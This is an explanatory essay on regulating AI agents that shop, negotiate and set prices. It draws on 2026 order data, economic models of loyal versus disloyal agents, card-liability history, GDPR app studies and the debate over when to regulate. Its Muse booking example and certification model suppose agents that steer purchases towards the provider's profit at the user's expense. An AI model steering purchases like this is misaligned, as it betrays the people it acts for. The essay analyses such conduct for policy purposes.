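# Regulating AI agents that act in markets: permissive rules, protective rules and shared prosperity

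## What AI agents do in markets and how they can be regulated

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with little step-by-step human direction. Unlike a chatbot that only lists flights for a traveller, an agent can also book one. As of late 2026, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all offer agents that shop and pay on their users' behalf. Older software of the same general kind sets prices for sellers and trades shares.

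Governments can let AI agents operate and apply general law after someone is harmed, or they can set conditions in advance, such as a public register, tests or duties towards users. The debate is usually about safety versus speed, but some supporters of advance rules go further and argue that without such rules, the economic gains from agents will go mainly to whoever owns them. Judging that claim requires knowing what agents do, who the parties to a transaction are, and what it would mean for the gains to reach most people.

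### One flight booking, party by party

An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. The agent provider is the company that offers or operates the agent for its users.

Suppose a traveller in Boston tells Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, to find a seat to Denver on Friday for under $400. Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate, according to the company announcement reported in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026). So it searches the airlines' websites, compares fares, picks one and enters the passenger's details. The traveller is the principal, Meta is the agent provider and the airline is the seller.

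The traveller has connected Muse to Link, a digital wallet run by the payments firm Stripe. To pay for the ticket, Muse sends Link a spending request. The traveller gets a notification, and Link releases a means of payment only after the traveller approves the request. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* sets out this sequence. If the airline accepts Link, Muse checks out with the traveller's saved payment method. If it doesn't, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved purchase. Muse enters the card number and the airline issues the ticket.

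Much of this could work differently. The approval step is Stripe's own design, and the company plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may buy without asking. The airline may also refuse to deal with Muse. Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, reports that Amazon blocks Muse and that users have had trouble at Delta, while Walmart welcomes agents.

Meta's interest in the sale also differs somewhat from the traveller's. Muse is free to use, and Meta hopes to cover its running costs with transaction fees on the purchases Muse makes, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Meta would therefore earn a fee even if the ticket isn't the best one for the traveller. This creates room for steering, which means directing a user's purchase towards an option that benefits the agent provider or a seller rather than the user.

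### What agents do in late 2026

Shopping has the best data, but the figures are easy to misread because headlines tend to combine three different things: visits in which a person clicks through from an AI assistant, sales in which AI played any part, and orders that an agent placed itself. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from a fraud-prevention company, separates them.

According to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), AI traffic to US retail sites on Cyber Monday was 91% higher than a year earlier. But Adobe counts people who followed a link and could then shop for themselves. The largest figure in circulation is a pre-season forecast of AI's influence on sales by Salesforce, a business software company. It expected $75.8 billion of AI-driven sales over Cyber Week, according to Agile Brand Guide's *Salesforce Data* (2026). Dynamic Business' *Retailers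 using AI agents are seeing bigger baskets this Cyber Week* gives the expected share as one purchase in five. Such a figure can include headphones that a shopper asked a chatbot about and then bought in the ordinary way.

Agents place a very small share of orders themselves. International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026) puts it below 1% of transactions on Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe recorded $20 million of these orders between those two days, as Landymore reports from the *New York Times*. Its total payments over the same period in 2025 were $40 billion, so agents accounted for about one dollar in 2,000, or less if Stripe's total grew this year. The count may be incomplete. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, notes that Link served about 200 agents in October but that OpenAI did not yet use it for agent purchases, and ChatGPT accounts for 18% of agent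 orders on Forter's network. Including the missing orders would not raise the share much.

Agent orders are growing fast, with Forter counting 197 times as many in Cyber Week 2026 as in the 2025 peak season. Forter sells services to merchants who worry about agents, and it publishes multiples rather than totals, so the 197 mostly reflects how close to zero the 2025 figure was. The rise within the autumn is more informative. Agent orders at the end of November were 16 times their level in the first week of September. Muse placed 53% of agent orders in the last week of November, and xAI's Grok placed 19%. The average agent order this season was $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Over the past 90 days the average travel order was $509, so the Denver flight is a fairly typical task for an agent.

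Trust seems to lag behind use. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Dynamic Business reports a Salesforce survey of 501 Australians in which 37% had tried a personal AI agent, though that doesn't mean they would let one spend their money.

Buying through an agent also has a weakness that better software will not entirely remove, because nobody can write down everything they want. The traveller who asks for a cheap Friday seat has not mentioned 5 a.m. departures or a four-hour wait in Chicago, so Muse has to guess. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey chapter on the open economic questions, compare this to a contract, which can never cover every case. Buyers may end up with worse purchases, and prices may stop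 reflecting what people want, because demand now includes the agents' errors. Hadfield and Koh show that prices would still reflect what people want if each buyer were too small to move the price and the errors were independent of one another and averaged out to zero. Independence looks doubtful when a single agent places half of all agent orders, but agents make under 1% of purchases, so the effect on prices can hardly be large yet.

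The errors need not hurt buyers. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which the gap between what agents choose and what people prefer lowers prices enough to leave consumers better off despite the mistakes. An earlier version of the chapter also cites a model in which errors can do harm. It covers matching, where each side has to suit the other, and every person has an AI clone that can search an unlimited population of other clones. When a good match depends on enough traits, small errors in the clone leave a person worse off than if they had met just two people directly.

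Meta advertises negotiation, but the evidence on it comes mainly from experiments. Hadfield and Koh describe tests in which language models, taking turns to make offers, bargained roughly as economic theory predicts. They also revive the economist Thomas Schelling's point that you can gain by sending a negotiator who is less eager to settle than you are. In theory, an AI agent's temperament is a setting, which makes it easier to choose than a human negotiator's. If buyer and seller both make their agents less eager to settle, each agent holds out for more, and the two sides miss deals that would have left both better off.

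Software took over part of the work of pricing and trading well before Muse. Algorithms set prices on digital platforms, and Hadfield and Koh cite their arrival in German petrol retailing in 2017. The main worry about them is algorithmic collusion, in which pricing software keeps prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement between people. In share markets, high-frequency programs buy and sell in fractions of a second. Adoption is harder to measure in both cases than in shopping, because a payment company can log an order that an agent placed, but a price doesn't show whether a person or a program set it.

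### An economy that nobody planned

Agents that shop, bargain and set prices will increasingly deal with one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for linked digital markets in which agents transact with each other. Most of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, which has a stake in the subject.

They classify such economies by origin and by boundary. An agent economy can arise spontaneously, as people adopt agents for their own reasons, or someone can build it on purpose, for instance to run experiments safely. Either kind can have a permeable boundary with the human economy, which lets money, goods and shocks pass through, or an impermeable one, which keeps them inside.

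Suppose two AI agents want to book the same accommodation on the same date for different users. They bid for it through a third agent. One gives way, and the other compensates it in a virtual currency, which the agent that gave way can spend later on something its own user cares about more. If that currency exchanges freely for dollars, a collapse in the agents' market reaches people's savings. If regulators restrict the exchange, much of the damage stays among the agents. Tomašev and colleagues favour some insulation, citing the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading is thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. They also accept that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, since people couldn't use it to book a hotel room. The choice is therefore how much insulation to have, and no single company can make it, because the insulation depends on what everyone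 else lets through.

Tomašev and colleagues predicted in 2025 that, without a change of course, the world would drift into an unplanned, open agent economy. The autumn of 2026 fits that prediction well. In the week of 7 September, only 15% of agent orders on Forter's network went through stores' ordinary web pages. The rest used commerce protocols, in which the store provides a checkout designed for agents. By the week of 23 November, after Muse arrived and began clicking through shops the way a customer does, the share going through ordinary pages had risen to 80%. Agents have moved into markets built for people, and Tomašev and colleagues concede that a fully open, unplanned "sandbox" is just agents taking part in the existing economy.

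A regulatory sandbox, which is different despite the similar name, is a supervised trial in which firms test a product with real customers under temporary, adapted rules. In the terms above, it is deliberate but open, since the customers and their money are real.

### Two questions about any set of rules

A permissive regime lets agents act without prior conditions and enforces general law after harm occurs. A protective regime sets conditions in advance, which may include testing, limits on what an agent may do, or registration in a public record that ties an agent or its provider to someone accountable. The conditions may also include duties to users, such as a duty of loyalty, which is a legal duty to act in the user's interest and not to profit at the user's expense.

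Rules for AI agents differ both in when they apply and in who bears the loss, so they don't fit on a single scale from lax to strict. Suppose Muse, an AI agent, books a non-refundable $400 ticket for Saturday instead of Friday. Someone has to bear that loss, and the law determines who. Liability is the legal duty to bear the loss or compensate for it. Combining the questions of when a rule applies and who bears the loss gives four regimes.

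| | User bears most losses | Provider bears most losses |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive: no conditions before launch | Anyone may offer a booking agent. The traveller pays for the wrong ticket unless the provider broke some general law. | Anyone may offer a booking agent. The provider refunds the wrong ticket. |
| Protective: conditions before launch | The provider must register and test its agent. Once it has, the traveller pays for the wrong ticket. | The provider must register and test its agent, and it also refunds the wrong ticket. |

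The rules in the top right-hand cell are lenient on entry and strict on responsibility. A start-up can launch without asking for permission, but it must pay for its mistakes rather than leave customers to do so. The rules in the bottom left-hand cell are strict on entry and lenient on responsibility, which may suit an established company because it can use having passed the test as a defence against customers' claims.

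Real laws are messier than this. The loss may fall on the airline, the wallet company or the traveller's bank, and a statute can split it between them. Rules also don't divide neatly into those that act before harm and those that act after it. A provider that expects to refund wrong tickets has a reason to test its agent before launch, so liability can prevent some of the same mistakes as an advance rule, as long as the traveller can find the provider and the provider has the money to pay. A duty of loyalty applies from the first day, but courts and regulators will mostly enforce it after someone has broken it.

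Agents still face rules under a permissive regime. Amazon's conditions of use already keep Muse out, and Stripe requires approval before Muse can spend. If the state sets no conditions, companies set their own, with their own interests in mind.

### What would count as shared prosperity

Shared prosperity means economic gains that reach most consumers, workers and smaller firms, not only the owners of AI systems. Sales figures are a poor guide to it. Adobe found that visitors who arrived from AI services on Cyber Monday brought retailers 103% more revenue per visit than other visitors. That is good for retailers, but the shoppers may have found what they wanted, spent more than they had planned, or already been set on buying before they asked an AI.

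Consumer prices are a closer measure of how widely the gains are shared. The useful comparison is between what people pay with and without an agent for the same airline seat on the same day, including fees. It has to cover people without agents because a seller who offers agents lower prices may charge everyone else more. Wages also matter, especially median pay after inflation and pay in the jobs that agents take over. Cheaper flights do little to make up for losing a job in a booking office. Because these measures can move in opposite directions, anyone who claims that a rule broadens the gains should specify which gains they mean.

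One can measure how smaller firms are doing by how many new sellers enter a market and survive, and by what share of agent orders goes to them. These measures deserve close attention because, according to Hadfield and Koh, agents generate data as they work, the data can improve the agents, and a firm can copy each improvement to all its agents at once. If that lowers the cost of each further sale, the biggest firms increase their lead.

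Another measure is access to good agents. Tomašev and colleagues cite early experiments in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. If the best agents cost the most, every negotiation shifts a little money towards people who could already afford them, and agents can negotiate far more often than people do. This is the easiest measure to collect. A consumer agency could give a free agent and an expensive one the same task, such as booking a Friday flight to Denver, and compare the prices they pay.

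## Testing the claim that regulation makes AI's gains broader

People who say that regulation will spread the gains from AI can mean three things. Some mean that most people won't benefit without it. Others mean only that more people will benefit with it. A few write as if good rules would be enough to produce shared prosperity. Evidence against one of these claims doesn't necessarily count against the others. If the gains from a technology have already spread widely without special rules, such rules weren't necessary, but they might still have helped.

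Carvão (2025) comes close to the first claim in *The Dual Imperative*, arguing that regulation is required because companies otherwise lack the incentive to do the research that would contain catastrophic risks from AI. John Nay and Troy Paredes, of the AI company Norm Ai, make a milder argument in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*. They argue that safeguards against abuse can support AI's adoption, because abuses can undercut people's trust in it, as long as regulators also drop older requirements that don't fit AI. Someone could accept all of that and still think AI would spread well enough without new rules.

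"Regulation" is also ambiguous here. Almost everyone in this debate wants courts that enforce contracts and punish fraud, and a permissive regime has those. An argument that markets need law is therefore not enough to justify licensing agents. The claim worth testing is that a protective regime, which sets conditions such as licensing in advance, makes AI's gains broader.

### What agents could add to a market, and what they could spoil

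In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. Buyers and sellers have to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that the other side keeps its word. Economists call the costs of this work transaction costs, and much of the expense is human labour. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do this work at very low cost, which would change how people buy and which tasks firms keep in-house.

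Easier search could help customers choose mobile phone contracts, for example. Many pick a contract that doesn't suit how they use their phones, and the phone companies profit from the mismatch. An agent could compare every tariff against a customer's past bills and choose the cheapest one. Shahidi and colleagues think agents are most likely to cut profits in markets like this, where firms earn money from customers' mistakes. Over time, if agents keep sending buyers to the better product, firms also have more reason to improve their products and less reason to spend on persuasion.

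Agents could also change bargaining, because their time costs so little. A person negotiating a holiday rental wants to finish quickly, but an agent can open talks in January 2026 about summer 2027 and keep going for months. Agents may also narrow gaps in experience. Someone who buys a house once a decade usually faces professionals who deal in houses every day, and an agent that draws on millions of past transactions could give the buyer some of their knowledge. If that works, it should matter most to people who could never afford an adviser, so the argument bears on shared prosperity as well as total wealth.

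Agents can cause problems when everyone has one. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. Help with writing applications has increased applicants' chances of being hired, so each applicant has good reason to use it. But when a tailored cover letter takes almost no effort, people apply for far more jobs. Many firms now report several times as many applications as in earlier years, which makes it harder for them to pick the right person. Economists call this congestion. It doesn't always require a government rule, because businesses can sometimes charge for whatever causes it. The internet company Cloudflare, for example, already lets website owners charge AI systems that crawl their pages.

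Sellers can also make prices harder to compare, for instance by adding charges late in the purchase. Partly because sellers found ways to obscure what they charged, the internet mostly didn't bring the prices of identical goods together, although many economists had expected it to because anyone could look prices up. A good agent may spot late fees, but sellers are already learning to write pages that influence language models. Easier search can even raise prices when products differ. For example, a tenant whose agent has found exactly the right flat is less likely to turn it down over the rent.

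An agent also knows a lot about its user, including how badly the user wants something. Sellers who get this information can charge each person the most that person will pay. Shahidi and colleagues expect that consumers will probably need regulation here, although they add that agents might protect their users by not revealing the information. They conclude in the abstract of the published chapter that the net effects on welfare "remain an empirical question". That seems right, because their argument gives good reasons to expect large savings in time and effort, but much weaker reasons to expect that buyers will keep them.

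### How rules could make people willing to delegate

An agreement negotiated by an AI agent is useful only if it is enforceable. If a landlord could ignore a rent that an agent had negotiated because no human had agreed to it, tenants would have little reason to negotiate through agents. Courts have to treat such agreements as binding, and they need a way to identify the person behind the agent, which is part of what the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield means by legal infrastructure. Ordinary contract law can provide much of this, however, so the need for enforceable contracts is a weak argument for a protective regime in particular.

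Hidden quality is a better one. In "The Market for Lemons" (1970), the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't. Buyers offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so they leave. The average car gets worse, buyers lower their offers, and more owners leave. In the extreme case trade stops, even though some owners would sell good cars at a fair price and buyers would gladly pay it.

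Shahidi and colleagues list used cars among the markets where agents could help, because an agent can check a seller's description against many other sources. But the buyer then has to judge the agent, and one that takes commission from a dealer may look just like one that doesn't. The buyer may never learn about a better car that the agent failed to mention.

People may also hold back because an agent with access to their bank account can lose far more through a single mistake than it is ever likely to save. If the law caps the user's loss, the user has less to fear, even if the agent is no better.

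### A market with loyal and disloyal agents

Suppose a loyal agent is worth £50 a year to its user, and a disloyal one, which steers purchases for its provider's benefit, costs its user £100 a year. Users can't tell them apart, but they know the share of agents that are loyal, *p*. A user who picks an agent at random can expect to gain 50*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 100 pounds a year.

If 60% of agents are loyal, the expected value of adopting one is minus £10, so nobody does, even though most agents on offer would have served their users well. If a regulator certifies agents and removes every disloyal one, at a cost of £8 per user, each user gets a loyal agent and comes out £42 ahead.

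| Share of agents that are loyal | Expected value per user without the rule | Value per user with the rule | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −£10, so nobody adopts | £42 | Creates the market |
| 75% | £12.50 | £42 | Adds £29.50 |
| 90% | £35 | £42 | Adds £7 |
| 98% | £47 | £42 | Costs £5 more than it saves |

Without certification, users break even when 66.7% of agents are loyal. Below that share, users gain only if the certification rule is in place. Between 66.7% and 94.7%, people would adopt agents anyway, and the rule makes them better off. Above 94.7%, there are so few disloyal agents that removing them costs more than tolerating them. Whether the rule is essential, helpful or wasteful therefore depends on the share of disloyal agents, which is hard for a regulator to observe for the same reason that it is hard for users.

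The example assumes perfect certification, which no real test will achieve, but the conclusion for the 60% market doesn't depend on it. If a quarter of the disloyal agents pass the test, about 86% of the remaining agents are loyal, and users still gain roughly £21 each after paying for the scheme. The test could miss up to 58% of disloyal agents before users would stay away again. At 90% loyal there is far less room for error, because a perfect test adds only £7.

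It also assumes that users know the share of loyal agents. If they believe it is 80% when it is 60%, they expect to gain £20 a year but actually lose £10, so adoption is a poor measure of benefit. Agent orders grew quickly in the autumn of 2026, so many people are using agents whose loyalty they can't easily check. They may be right that most agents are loyal, or they may not have noticed the losses yet.

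The example also keeps the share of loyal agents fixed, whereas in Akerlof's market the good sellers leave. Suppose a loyal provider refuses commissions and must charge £20 a year to cover its costs, while a disloyal one covers its costs from commissions and charges nothing extra. In the market where 75% of agents are loyal, users will pay at most £12.50 for an agent they can't judge. Loyal providers can't survive on that, so they leave, and the market collapses even though it started above the break-even point. They can now survive only if at least 80% of agents are loyal to begin with. With certification, users could pay £20 for the agent and £8 for the scheme and still keep £22.

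Two further assumptions make the rule look better. The first is that users are identical and care only about the average outcome, which leaves out people who would pay to try an agent and quickly drop a bad one. The second is that users have no other way to learn about quality. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to vet new agents using benchmarks, word of mouth and even their existing agents, though they worry that providers will game the benchmarks. If a private certifier could do the same job for £8, users would get their £42 without the state. The case for compulsory certification depends on private certifiers doing the job worse, perhaps because the providers they judge also pay them.

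A cap on losses would also get people to adopt agents. Suppose the law limits a user's loss from a disloyal agent to £20 and makes the provider pay the other £80. If 60% of agents are loyal, a user can expect to gain £22 a year and adopts one without certification. But providers pay out an average of £32 per user. If the £100 lost to a disloyal agent is wasted, users and providers together are still £10 worse off per user. The cap creates an overall gain only if it leads providers to fix or withdraw disloyal agents.

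### What happened when Congress capped card losses

The United States tried this with credit cards. In the 1960s the terms of most cards made the holder liable for whatever a thief bought until the holder reported the loss. *Consumer Protection -- Credit Card Protection Under the Truth in Lending Act* (Dees, 1971) describes a Texaco customer who left a card with a petrol station attendant the first time it was used and didn't report it missing. Four months later Texaco billed the customer for $570 of other people's purchases. The court held that the customer had accepted the terms printed on the card and had to pay, so enforcing the contract protected the company.

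In October 1970 Congress capped cardholders' liability for unauthorised use after 24 January 1971 at $50. A card company could collect anything only if it met several conditions, such as giving customers a stamped form for reporting a lost card. Dees expected companies to bear most of the losses and to pass part of them on to shops and customers.

The share of American families with a bank card such as Visa or MasterCard then rose from 16% in 1970 to 68% in 1998, according to *Federal Reserve Bulletin* figures reported by News On 6 (2000). This growth fits the idea that people delegate more when the law limits their losses. But credit outstanding on bank cards had already doubled, from $800 million to $1.7 billion, in the 18 months to June 1969, according to figures that Dees cites. And 51% of families had a card of some kind in 1970, counting those from shops and petrol companies. Since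 this was before the cap took effect, the cap can't have been a precondition for widespread card ownership. However, companies had posted many of these cards to people who never asked for them, so the 51% overstates how many people had chosen to take the risk.

A 1978 Supreme Court ruling offers a rival explanation. It let national banks charge customers anywhere in the country the interest rates allowed in the bank's home state. The Week's *A brief history of credit cards* describes that ruling as the turning point, and notes that 43% of families had a card by 1983. But the rise from 16% to 43% covers eight years before the ruling as well as five after it. The cap and the ruling each applied to the whole country at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and these figures can't separate the two causes.

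The card case is more persuasive about incentives. When the cap took effect, Time magazine called it a new incentive for companies to crack down on fraud, after a year in which thieves had taken an estimated $30 million in goods and services from 15 oil companies. A card company, unlike its customers, can redesign the card or refuse a suspicious purchase. The growth figures show at least that the industry kept expanding after the loss moved to card companies.

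This supports liability more than prior approval. The cap let a company issue cards without first proving that its system was safe, and made it pay when the system failed. The same law did restrict companies in advance by banning them from sending people cards they hadn't requested. Opponents told Congress that the ban would keep new card companies out, because mass mailing was the only practical way to build a customer base. The growth in card ownership doesn't show whether they were right, since established companies could have supplied all of it.

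The comparison with AI agents is also imperfect. Congress capped losses from use by people with no authority to use the card, but a shopping agent usually has its user's authority. A cap written for theft may therefore not help a traveller whose agent books Saturday instead of Friday.

### Whether confidence in the rules leads people to use AI

Recent surveys test the trust argument more directly. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) draws on a model of survey answers that Gillespie and colleagues built for the consulting firm KPMG in 2025. In that model, trust in AI was most strongly linked to confidence in how institutions govern AI, with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.11 for knowledge and training. If these links were causal, a government could increase trust in AI more by building credible oversight than by running courses.

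Clear rules may increase trust in AI without increasing its use. *The AI Adaptation Gap in Higher Education* (2026) analysed answers from 1,254 students, lecturers and administrative staff. After adjustment for other factors, people who found their institution's AI policy clear tended to trust AI more (coefficient 0.223) but not to use it more (−0.002). Trust had a modest link to use (0.106). Even if policy clarity increases trust and trust increases use, a one-unit rise in clarity would raise use by only about 0.02 units this way. Use was much more strongly linked to how useful people found AI (0.322). The study covered policies at universities and colleges, and trust may matter more in shopping, because giving AI a credit card is riskier than writing an essay with it. The result still undermines the simple argument that rules build trust and trust leads to adoption.

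Other research finds a stronger link. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), on people who use chatbots for emotional support, cites several studies in which trust predicted AI adoption. But it notes that most such studies measure trust and use at a single moment, which makes it hard to tell which came first. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, reports that people with more experience of AI tend to trust it more. Trust may therefore lead to use, or the reverse. Some people may also be more trusting in general, whether of regulators, AI systems or strangers.

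Confidence in governance can also differ from governance itself, since someone may feel well protected in a country with few rules, or badly protected in a country with hundreds that nobody enforces. A survey of attitudes can't show what would happen if a government introduced certification. A government could learn more by introducing it in some regions before others, then comparing how many people used agents and what they paid. Far more adults shop with AI than trust it to handle transactions. Without such a comparison, this gap could mean that people are waiting for better rules or for better agents.

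### What rules cost new and growing firms

The certification example assumed a cost of £8 per user, but much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed. Suppose instead that certification costs each provider £800,000 a year. A provider with 100,000 users would pay £8 per user, but one with 10,000 would pay £80, which is more than a loyal agent is worth. The rule would then protect users but also shut out small providers.

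The best-known evidence of such an effect comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and restricts what companies may do with personal data. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and quarterly launches of new apps fell by 47.2%.

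The apps that disappeared had few users, with a combined market share of about 3%. The drop in new apps is the greater worry. Developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so when fewer apps enter, some successes are lost along with the failures. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Janßen and colleagues put the decline into a model of how people choose between apps, and estimated that consumer surplus, the value that users get beyond what they pay, would be 32% lower in the long run. If apps are much closer substitutes than they estimated, the loss is about 13%. Neither estimate includes the value of better privacy, although the share of new apps asking for sensitive permissions fell from about 50% to 44%.

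The study has no proper control group, since nearly every app developer in the world had some reason to respond to the law. Janßen and colleagues compared apps from the EU with apps from six distant countries, including Japan and India. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of the EU apps left the store, as did between 37.7% and 50% of the apps from each of the other countries. They take the similar rates as a sign that the law's reach was global, but the rates would also be similar if something other than the law removed the apps.

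Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, attribute the loss of apps to Google. Google had announced new technical requirements in December 2017 and was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store for the first time in a decade. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, and Apple's store had no comparable drop. Janßen and colleagues had pointed out that apps asking for sensitive permissions left at nearly twice the rate of others. But Google was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, so either the GDPR or Google's removals could explain that pattern.

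The evidence that the law reduced new apps is stronger, and the estimate of lost consumer surplus depends on that reduction. New launches also roughly halved on Apple's store, where Google's clean-up can't have been responsible. But launches started to fall before May 2018, which could be because developers saw the law coming or because the market was filling up. When Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, one in seven reported removing an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The law very probably discouraged some new apps, but how many is much less certain than the 47.2% figure suggests.

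Governments often exempt small firms from regulations, but this gives those firms a reason to stay small. French firms take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen, 2023) used patents to test whether firms held back from innovating in order to stay below the threshold.

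Aghion and colleagues found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Since firms of different sizes may differ in other ways, the researchers also looked at what happened when demand grew in the foreign markets that a firm already sold to. Firms generally innovated more in response, but those just below the threshold responded much less. The researchers then used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the duties act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation by 5.7%, which is enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. They put the welfare loss at 2.2% of consumption or more.

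This is stronger evidence than the app study, because firms well away from the threshold provide a comparison. The economy-wide figures still depend on the model. The damage was confined to patents for small improvements, because a firm with a major invention expects to grow well past 50 employees, so the threshold hardly affects its decision. The duties also shifted innovation towards labour-saving technology, even though they were meant to protect workers. In a summary of the work, Aghion and colleagues stress that they measured only the rules' harms, and that the rules could still be worthwhile if people value job security highly enough.

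A rule for AI agents could easily repeat the French pattern. If certification applied only to providers with more than a million users, a provider with 950,000 would have a reason to stop growing. Duties that increase gradually with size would weaken that incentive, though they would be harder to write and enforce.

### Whether Europe's lag proves the rules are to blame

Opponents of strict rules often point to Europe, which has extensive digital regulation and few leading technology companies. European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies for 73%. CERRE's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026) notes that the argument has become more pressing with the EU's renewed attention to competitiveness. CERRE is a European research centre on regulation whose members include Amazon and Microsoft.

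The legal scholar Anu Bradford accepts that Europe lags, but argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that it would do so even with lighter digital rules. Its market is split between languages and national laws, so companies find it hard to grow across borders. Amazon began by selling books to a huge English-speaking public, and no European bookseller had a comparable market. European start-ups can often find early funding but struggle to raise larger sums later. Harsh bankruptcy laws make failure more damaging. The EU also attracts fewer talented immigrants than America, where immigrants founded 55% of billion-dollar companies. In a later summary, Bradford adds that rigid labour markets make it harder for skilled people to move between firms.

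These are good reasons not to blame the whole gap on digital regulation, but they don't show that digital regulation does no harm. Bradford lists other plausible causes but doesn't measure how much each contributes, and a comparison of two continents that differ in so many ways is unlikely to reveal that. The evidence on new apps concerns changes within one industry over three years, so Europe's weak capital markets do little to explain it.

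Several of Bradford's alternative causes, such as bankruptcy codes, rules on hiring and firing, and differing national requirements, are themselves regulation. The French threshold is an example of a labour law that can hold firms back. So Europe might well gain from lighter regulation in some areas while keeping its digital rules. For AI agents, this suggests that a single EU-wide certificate could help small providers if it replaced the separate requirements in each country, but would hurt them if it were added on top.

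### Why even a good rule may not be enough

In the earlier example, where 60% of agents are loyal, certification turns a loss of £10 into a gain of £42. The user keeps the full £42 if the agent is free. If only one provider passes the test, it can charge almost £42 a year, and users will still pay because they are slightly better off than with no agent. The provider then gets nearly all of the gain that the rule created.

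Competition would prevent this, but economists disagree about how much of it to expect. Shahidi and colleagues note that companies can copy software at almost no cost, which should keep prices low and might even make agents free. But they also note that providers may need their own large AI models, which few companies can afford to train. Le Quesne, Counsell and Sin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, a literature review for New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, find that economists widely see the market for such models as prone to concentration.

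Le Quesne and colleagues also say AI will affect the economy mainly through labour markets, and report broad agreement that the gains will probably be uneven. Certifying agents as loyal doesn't help a travel clerk whose customers now book through them. It may speed up the loss of that job, since people will hand more of the work to agents they trust. Unlike certification, competition policy and taxes can address these effects.

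## Deciding whether to regulate now or wait

Even a helpful rule can come too early or too late. A government that acts now has to guess how people will use agents in five years. If it waits, it may find that the harm has already happened, or that firms have built their businesses around the practices that cause it. The regulator in the certification example knew what the rule would cost and how much harm it would prevent. Nobody knows either figure for real markets, because agents still place under 1% of online orders. The right time to act therefore depends on how governments can learn these figures and which mistakes they can correct afterwards.

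### The case for letting agents act first

In his late 2024 essay *Regulating AI*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman sets out six principles for speeding up AI development while keeping it safe. The first is to consider what people lose when AI is delayed, as well as the risk of harm. If rules slow down AI, some patients wait longer for new drugs, and some people die in crashes that self-driving cars would have avoided.

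Furman also wants regulators to compare AI with people rather than with perfection. If an agent books the wrong day once in 200 trips, for example, they would compare that with how often travellers make the same mistake themselves. Furman would even accept AI that is slightly worse than people today, because it improves faster than they do.

Three of the principles concern how governments regulate. Governments should remove existing obstacles, including the growing patchwork of state AI laws, which Furman would override with federal law. Where AI needs new rules, the agencies that already oversee cars, medicines or share trading should write them, because a single AI regulator would be easier for big companies to capture. Governments should also avoid rules that protect established firms from competition, and Furman treats big technology companies' enthusiasm for regulation as a warning sign.

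The last principle is that regulating AI can't solve every problem AI causes. Regulators can hardly tell in advance which advances will replace jobs or widen inequality, so Furman would deal with those effects through training, wage subsidies and more progressive taxes. Making developers ask permission first would delay the benefits. The opposite default, letting anyone try a new product without asking, is often called permissionless innovation.

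Weighing what is lost by delaying AI doesn't always favour waiting to regulate, because a large enough harm can justify an early rule. Furman contrasts this approach with a European one that delays AI until it is proven absolutely safe. That describes the EU's AI Act poorly, since the Act lets companies launch most AI systems without approval. Comparing AI agents with people also works better for some harms than for others. Travellers sometimes book the wrong day themselves, but an AI agent could make that mistake for half the customers in a market, which no human shopper has done.

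### The case for acting early

The legal scholar Christoph Busch (2026), in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper for the research centre CERRE, accepts that early rules may misjudge a technology whose direction is still uncertain, but thinks the risk of acting too late is now greater. The EU's main platform laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, arrived when a few large platforms already dominated and intervening had become difficult and costly. Agent markets haven't settled yet, so rules can still shape them more easily.

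Busch also argues that doing nothing could slow the market. If providers don't know whether a contract made by an agent is valid, some may stay out of Europe, and some consumers may not trust the agents on offer. Other providers may go ahead anyway, leaving people who buy through an agent with less protection than people who buy for themselves. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or commented on the work, but CERRE says they bear no responsibility for its contents.

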